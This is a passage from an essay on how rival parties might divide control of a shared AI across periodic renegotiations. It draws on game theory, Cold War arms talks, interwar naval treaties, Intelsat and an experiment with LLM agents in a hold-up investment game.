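The cap does less to discourage building a weapon that lasts. Suppose A gains a permanent lead that would entitle it to 74 units under Nash's rule. With a cap of 5, its share rises from 50 to 55, 60, 65, 70 and then 74 over five resets. Its gains above 50 add up to 74 units over those resets, compared with 120 if its share had risen to 74 immediately, so the cap reduces them by less than two-fifths.

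A party could also accept a small change in its share but demand something the cap does not cover, such as a veto, a side payment or the right to host the AI's data centres. If the shares are votes, a party whose share falls from 52 to 49 per cent loses its majority, even though the change is within a 5-point cap.

Averaging works against a different tactic, the last-minute build-up. If the shares depend on each party's average strength over the past five years, a weapon completed in the final year counts for only a fifth of its strength. The other party also has longer to notice and respond. But a party can still get full credit by building at the start of the five years. Each party would then spend the same 15 units as before, either all at the start if weapons last, or 3 a year if they have to be replaced every year.

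An average can also lag too far behind the current value. Suppose A's chance of prevailing was 0.5 for four years and has just risen to 0.9, for an average of 0.58. Under Nash's rule, A would receive 54.8 units, slightly more than the 54 it could expect by leaving. With a power weight of 0.2, it would receive only 51.6 and would do better to leave. Averaging and a low power weight might each work alone, but together they would give A too little.

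A party could try to evade the average by acquiring strength that others had held for years. It could buy a company whose data centres had been running for five years, or ally with a country that had long been well armed. The treaty would have to specify whether those earlier years counted towards the acquiring party's average. It would also need a rule for counting secret weapons. If only declared weapons counted, parties would have a reason to reveal them early, but doing so would also show their rivals what to attack.

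The strictest rule would give no credit for anything built after the treaty was signed. If it worked, nobody could raise their share by building between resets. But parties that saw the rule coming would build before signing, as they would before a permanent deal. They could prevent this by choosing a cut-off date that had already passed, but they would then need records from that date that both of them trusted.

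After signing, the parties would argue about what was new. An owner could replace every chip in an old data centre and claim it was still the same one, or pay a company outside the treaty to build a new one. It could also build for civilian purposes and keep the military benefit. Counting all improvements as new would eventually make the records meaningless, because most of the equipment they described would no longer exist.

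A no-credit rule also would not change what a party could do with its new capacity if it left. If data centres built after signing made leaving worthwhile for A, the parties could raise A's share to keep it in, but that would give A credit for the data centres that the rule excludes.

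## What past renegotiations and experiments show

The contest model predicts that parties will build threat capacity before a renegotiation they can see coming. History is only a rough test of this, because states also arm out of fear and governments support new industries for commercial reasons. A convincing case needs a date known in advance, shares that depended on strength, and evidence that a party built capacity because of the negotiation. The nuclear arms talks of the 1970s come closest. The naval treaties between the world wars and the satellite organisation Intelsat also had known dates, but the evidence about motives is much weaker.

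### Weapons built as bargaining chips

In May 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a five-year Interim Agreement. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 long-range missiles on land and 950 on submarines, and the United States 1,054 on land and 744 on submarines. *SALT II*, an official history from the U.S. Department of Defense, explains that the agreement froze both arsenals at their existing levels, with some room for growth. The larger Soviet numbers made up for the American lead in warheads and accuracy.

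The two governments began negotiating a replacement that November. American officials considered three ceilings on the total number of missile launchers and bombers: 2,200 (the American level at the time), 2,500 (the Soviet level), and a reduction to about 1,500. The first two were based on existing forces, so each side had reason to think that what it built would affect the new limits.

American officials defended several weapons as "bargaining chips" for these talks, which they could offer to give up in return for concessions. In the contest model, a party instead keeps its weapon and receives a larger share because of it. Either use gives a party reason to build before the talks, but a party that built a weapon only for leverage should be willing to trade it away.

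| Programme | Case for it as leverage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard missile defence | It would give the Soviet Union a reason to limit its offensive missiles | A 1972 treaty allowed each country two defended sites, and a 1974 protocol allowed one |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs) | They would persuade the Soviet Union to accept a ban | Both countries deployed them |
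| Trident submarine | New weapons would get the talks moving | The United States kept the programme |
| Long-range cruise missile | It would bring similar Soviet weapons into the talks | The United States accepted some limits but planned to build thousands |

Safeguard is the best evidence that leverage was a motive. President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, argued that it would help them obtain limits on Soviet missiles, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press). A U.S. State Department memo from the period advised that delaying the second phase would do little harm if construction of the first continued, but that if Congress rejected the second phase, the Soviets might lose almost all incentive to accept mutual limits. The government paper *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) reported that Congress would never approve the full system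 and that the four-site version tended to win support only as a bargaining chip. Without the talks, the United States might not have deployed Safeguard at all.

The United States did trade away most of Safeguard, though it is less clear how much it gained in return. The Soviet Union had already wanted an agreement on missile defences alone. The National Security Archive reports that Soviet leaders had concluded that a race in missile defences was not in their interest, so they might have accepted that part of the deal even without Safeguard.

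MIRVs had a worse result for the country that introduced them. Scoville (1977) argues in *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control* that the United States no longer needed them for security once the 1972 treaty limited Soviet missile defences. The Defense Department then justified them as a way to persuade the Soviet Union to agree to a ban. Instead, after the United States deployed them on a large scale, the Soviet Union would not give up the right to do the same. A provisional accord at Vladivostok in November 1974 allowed each country 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet Union had not deployed any by then, and the United States had about 1,000 by early 1977.

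Scoville opposed bargaining chips, but the Defense Department's history supports his account of their consequences. American officials feared that a few hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. If they were right, each side's new weapons left both less secure, as happens when both parties arm before a reset and their shares stay the same.

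### How a bargaining chip became hard to trade

The cruise missile shows how an owner's motives can change. The American version was about 20 feet long, fitted into a submarine's torpedo tube, flew very low and looked about as big as a seagull on radar. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, reports that the Defense Department proposed it within a month of signing the 1972 SALT I agreements, without the long debate that usually preceded a new strategic weapon.

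The two men most responsible were Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, and John Foster, his director of research. Laird wanted to show that the United States would match the Soviet build-up. Foster worried that Soviet air defences might learn to stop the warheads of ballistic missiles. Huisken finds neither man's reasoning convincing, but he sees clear evidence that bargaining was a motive. The Soviet Union had apparently refused to discuss its own naval cruise missiles, and American officials concluded that it would keep refusing until the United States had something comparable.

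Huisken suggests, tentatively, that Soviet leaders at first dismissed the cruise missile as a bargaining chip. They became seriously concerned in 1974 or early 1975, when the programme was already established in the United States. This fits Spaniel's model of offering a rival concessions not to build a weapon, in which the rival gets no concession for a weapon it would not choose to finish. The missile gained bargaining value as the American armed forces and their European allies came to want it, but by then they were reluctant to give it up. Scoville reports that Kissinger, who had supported the missile as a chip, was surprised that the Pentagon would "fall in love" with it.

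The disagreement delayed a new treaty for more than four years. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it, as SALT II, in June 1979. It let each country equip 120 aircraft with long-range cruise missiles before having to give up any missiles with MIRVs in exchange. A protocol limited land- and sea-based cruise missiles to a range of 600 kilometres, but only until the end of 1981. The United States therefore gave up little of its cruise missile programme, which included plans to build 3,400 of the air-launched version between 1980 and 1986.

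The missile also imposed costs on the Soviet Union. In August 1975, the Soviet ambassador told Kissinger that his government had hoped to request large cuts in military spending, but that American cruise missiles would force it to pay for more air defence and its own cruise missile programme, neither of which it had planned. By February 1979, the Soviet Union was testing an air-launched cruise missile over ranges of about 750 miles.

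A former participant in the talks recalls in The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory* that supporters of virtually every strategic weapon of the SALT decade called it a bargaining chip at some point. He says that the United States deployed all of these weapons in quantity, though Safeguard was an exception. The frequent use of the label also raises a doubt about motives, since officials who wanted a weapon for other reasons could call it a bargaining chip to win votes in Congress. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reports that the Nixon administration argued that new weapons would help the talks succeed and might be even more necessary if the talks failed, an argument that supports a weapon whatever the outcome.

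Some of the buildup had more to do with bargaining at home. Scoville reports that Nixon supported faster work on Trident to win the military chiefs' approval of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Before SALT II, Carter proposed raising civil defence spending by 45 per cent and sought money for a new land-based missile, partly, it seems, to appease the treaty's opponents. The contest model leaves out this domestic bargaining because it treats each party as a single decision-maker. A government that needed its armed forces' consent to a reset might have to approve new weapons to get it, even if the division rule gave no weight to strength.

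### Limits that did not follow existing strength

The Vladivostok accord is also evidence against a simple version of the contest model. In October 1974, Brezhnev offered a ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. Kissinger told President Gerald Ford that the United States planned to have only 1,976, and that the Soviet Union could gain no meaningful advantage from its extra 200. He still insisted on equal numbers because he feared the reaction in Congress, which had demanded equality in any future agreement. Both sides accepted 2,400, so the United States gained the right to 424 more than it planned to have, without first building them.

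A demand for equality affected this number more than the size of either arsenal did. But possible future strength still mattered. Ford defended the ceilings by comparing them with intelligence estimates of what the Soviet Union would build without an agreement. Supporters of the values handshake likewise expect rational parties to bargain over what each could build, not only over what it has. Yet both countries kept building during the negotiations.

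Much of the Soviet build-up began too early for SALT to explain it. The Defense Department's history traces the build-up to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when American superiority helped force the Soviet Union to back down. Scoville adds that the Interim Agreement froze Soviet land-based forces near the level of about 1,600 missiles that they had reached a year earlier, which was apparently as many as the Soviet Union wanted. The timing would fit either a country that built first to obtain a high limit or one that signed only after it had finished building.

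After the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers, the Soviet Union built larger missiles. It had refused to define exactly how much larger a replacement missile could be, while the United States declared that it would accept an increase in volume of about 32 per cent. Huisken estimates that one new Soviet missile, the SS-19, had a volume of 100 cubic metres, 45 per cent more than the 69 cubic metres of the missile it replaced. Larger missiles could carry more and heavier warheads. A cap on one kind of threat capacity in a shared AI agreement, such as the number of chips, could similarly lead the parties to improve something else.

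### A rush before a ban

The sharpest response to a known date came after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. Its ban on underground nuclear explosions above 150 kilotons was not due to begin until 31 March 1976. Scoville reports that the United States conducted 15 tests of that size in the 20 months before the deadline, or nine a year, compared with three in the previous three years. American weapons developers also used the treaty to get extra money for testing from Congress, and Soviet developers tested faster too.

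The developers wanted to do work before it became illegal, not to raise their country's share in a negotiation. Parties might hurry in the same way to build threat capacity if a rule gave no credit for capacity built after a certain date.

Scoville also gives two cases in which a country gained an agreement by stopping first. President John F. Kennedy halted American nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 and concluded a treaty banning them about two months later. Nixon ended the American biological warfare programme in 1969, and countries signed a convention against such weapons in 1972. But neither agreement divided anything among its members, and both governments could continue with other weapons. The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal, and both countries then tested more often than before.

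### Naval limits with an expiry date

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Britain and Japan welcomed a pause in building battleships but resisted the ratio, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. According to the encyclopedia entry *London Naval Treaties*, further agreements in 1930 would last until 1936, and the signatories promised to meet again in five years. So they all knew when they would reopen the limits.

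Japan began preparing well before the London naval conference of December 1935. In September 1934, according to The World War II Multimedia Database, an American naval attaché reported that Japan would demand equality and renounce the Washington treaty by the end of the year. In October, Japan proposed a "common upper limit" for total tonnage. It also announced that year that it would not extend the treaties, and began planning the enormous Yamato-class battleships. At the conference, the United States and Britain refused to grant equality, and Japan withdrew.

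The Yamato plans fit the model only in part. They improved what Japan could expect after leaving the treaties, but Japan had already decided not to extend the treaties when it made the plans. It does not appear to have wanted the ships mainly to get better terms within the system. The existing limits also prevented much of the building that the model predicts before the reset, so the main race could begin only when the limits expired.

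The United States also built warships before the conference. Congress passed a law in 1934 to bring the fleet up to the size the treaties allowed. American officials were worried about Japan's threat to trade in East Asia, so security is enough to explain the programme. There was some hope that Japan would moderate its demands because the United States was determined to build vigorously if the talks failed. Japan did not, and the threat of a larger American fleet, though credible, failed to produce an agreement.

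The naval powers that remained signed a weaker treaty in March 1936. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, Davis (1936), who led the American delegation, regretted that the treaty did not reduce total tonnage and that neither Japan nor Italy had yet signed, but called these omissions unavoidable. The failure resembles that of an agreement whose fixed terms a party outgrows and leaves. But Japan wanted equal rights, not just a share that matched its present fleet, so a rule that followed existing tonnage might have left it as dissatisfied as the old ratio did.

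### Satellites and the interim terms of Intelsat

Intelsat is closer in form to a jointly controlled AI, because its members owned a single system and voted on how to run it. Its founding agreement of 1964 was interim, "pending the working out of definitive arrangements" (UK FCDO, 1966). Members met in Washington in February and March 1969 to begin negotiating the final terms, which took effect in 1973 and reduced the American share of the vote.

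Meanwhile, European countries were developing their own satellites. France and Germany began the Symphonie programme after signing a friendship treaty in 1963. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes two communications satellites and a network of ground stations that could carry television, telephone calls and data. An independent system would have given the Europeans an alternative if the Intelsat negotiations failed, so the timing fits the prediction.

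The motive is less clear. Symphonie served European firms and governments that wanted a place in a new industry, and it would have done so even if Intelsat's voting rules had been permanent. According to a history published by the European Space Agency, any European project had to overcome an American technological lead and find a viable role within Intelsat. This sounds more like an effort to catch up commercially than preparation for a breakdown. Europe had also failed to develop its own rocket, and its governments were seeking American help with launches. For satellites offering international public telecommunications, American leaders tied that help to Intelsat's new terms. A European satellite was therefore a weak outside option if the United States could refuse to launch it.

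The United States prepared by drafting proposals. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American briefing paper, sets out the position the country had taken since October 1967. A governing body of about 18 members would make the main decisions, and an annual assembly of all members would have little importance. ComSat, the American company that managed the system, would keep managing it for the time being. These proposals would not have left the United States better off if the talks had broken down. The American share of the vote still fell, so the case gives little support to the idea that threat capacity determined the outcome.

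None of these historical cases reveals what the parties would have built under permanent terms, so none gives a figure for the waste.

### A game about productive investment

In laboratory contests over a prize, people tend to spend more than the standard model predicts, so equally matched parties might each spend more than the 15 units the model gives for the 100-unit example. Renegotiation can also discourage a party from making a useful investment, because others may claim most of the benefit. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

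Suppose A can spend 12 units on research that would raise the shared AI's value from 100 to 120 units, without changing what either party could get from a breakdown. Under Nash's rule, each party's share would rise from 50 to 60 at the next reset. A would spend 12 units to gain 10, so it would not do the research, even though the two parties together would gain 8 units after A's spending. If a clause that no reset could reopen gave A 15 of the extra 20 units, A would gain 3 units after its spending and B would gain 5. These figures extend the example and do not come from a published study.

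*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar problem. A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but makes it no more useful to anyone else. The adaptation would leave the two parties $4,000 better off in total. But if the buyer sets the price afterwards, it can offer almost nothing, and the seller will accept because it has already spent the $8,000. A seller who foresees this will not adapt the product.

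An option contract can solve the problem by letting the buyer purchase the product for $15,000 and ruling out any sale if the buyer declines. The buyer will pay that price only for an adapted product, so a seller who adapts earns $7,000 after costs. If the contract instead allows the buyer to decline and propose a lower price, game theory predicts that the seller will lose this protection.

People did not behave quite as the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment, the economists Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz had 236 pairs of people each play one of four versions of the game for small sums in euros. Yao and colleagues later gave the same versions to pairs of AI agents based on two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and told each agent to maximise its own side's profit. The table shows how often the seller invested.

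| Contract | Prediction | Human pairs | AI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no investment | 41.5% of 53 | 0% |
| Automatic sale at a fixed price | no investment | 23.4% of 64 | 0% |
| Option, with no renegotiation | investment | 90.9% of 55 | 100% |
| Option, with renegotiation allowed | no investment | 67.2% of 64 | 0% |

Each percentage for the AI pairs comes from 288 games. The contract that allowed renegotiation encouraged many people to invest but did not encourage the AI agents to do so. Hoppe and Schmitz think that people treated the contract price as a reference point for what each party deserved, even though the buyer could ignore it. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a fifth version with no contract, in which the instructions only named $15,000 as a common price. The AI sellers did not invest in that version either.

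Since no AI seller had invested when the buyer could set the price, the researchers also asked AI buyers what they would offer for a product the seller had already adapted. The buyers offered at most $1,000 for a product worth $22,000, so the sellers were right to expect that they would not recover their costs.

### Whether the agents followed the incentives

The models might have known the textbook answer to the hold-up problem and repeated it without working through the numbers. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the prices in 32 business scenarios. In half of them, the option price was so low that the buyer would purchase even an unadapted product, so the seller would gain nothing by adapting it. None of the 48 AI sellers in those games adapted it. In other scenarios, adapting the product would secure a sale at a loss. Only nine of those games reached the point where the seller chose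 whether to invest, all with Opus as the seller, and Opus declined every time.

The result also did not depend on the instruction to maximise profit. In another 1,152 games, the researchers compared agents with and without it. Both groups invested every time under the option that ruled out renegotiation and never when the buyer could set a new price. Some of the other prompts still described the payoffs as profit, so the agents without the instruction still had some hint of what to aim for.

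In a final test, the buyer was the investor and a simple computer program was the seller. Opus and Sol chose the most profitable level of investment in all 768 decisions. They invested when they could set the price and invested nothing when the program set it. Two smaller models did much worse when they could set the price. GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of about $89,000 out of a possible $137,000, mostly because it offered far more than the minimum the program would have accepted. The loss fell to about $37,000 when the instructions explained how the program would respond.

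The experiment suggests that some agents look ahead to a renegotiation and act on what they expect. It does not show that AI agents would arm before a reset, because it concerned useful investment and neither side could build anything to harm the other. Agents that looked ahead in the same way in the contest model would have reason to spend the predicted 15 units each, but the study did not test this.

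The results also suggest that an informal norm against threats may have little effect on agents like these if it works because people feel entitled to certain terms. A norm could still matter if it changed what each agent expected the other to do, and therefore which choice was best for it. Such an effect is unlikely in the hold-up game, because the buyer gains by offering a low price whatever the parties have said before.

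The main results come from only two advanced models, and Opus never played against itself. The comparison with people combines separate experiments with different instructions and rewards. Yao and colleagues note that every game was played only once, and that reputation or repeated dealings might make renegotiable contracts work better. Parties to a shared AI would meet again after every reset except the last.

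### Applying the evidence to a shared AI

The SALT cases support the limited claim that governments sometimes build weapons partly to influence a negotiation and then find them hard to give up. AI infrastructure may be even harder to give up. Cruise missiles had supporters in the armed forces and among American allies, but a large data centre could also have millions of customers. A party that built one to gain leverage would face pressure to keep it after a reset, whatever its original plan.

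Improving a separate AI could also take less time than developing a weapon. The Defense Department proposed the cruise missile in 1972 and planned to produce the air-launched version from 1980, so it could not have finished the weapon within the five years of the Interim Agreement. A party that already had chips and trained staff might improve a separate AI within months, so it could respond to a reset date that was quite close, and its rival would have less time to notice.

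The consequences of failure are harder to compare. Each country still had its own arsenal when SALT stalled, and the naval powers kept their fleets when Japan withdrew. A breakdown over a shared AI could destroy something all the parties relied on. That risk could discourage them from building threat capacity, as in the contest model, so evidence from the arms talks might overstate the problem. It might understate the problem if control of the AI's goals were worth much more than a few hundred missile launchers.

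Intelsat avoids some of these differences because its members shared a working system, but a failed negotiation over satellite communications did not threaten anyone's survival. The small laboratory games also lacked that danger, and their players knew exactly what each outcome was worth. States dividing control of an AI would have to guess the value of each outcome, and might build more threat capacity because they feared guessing wrong.
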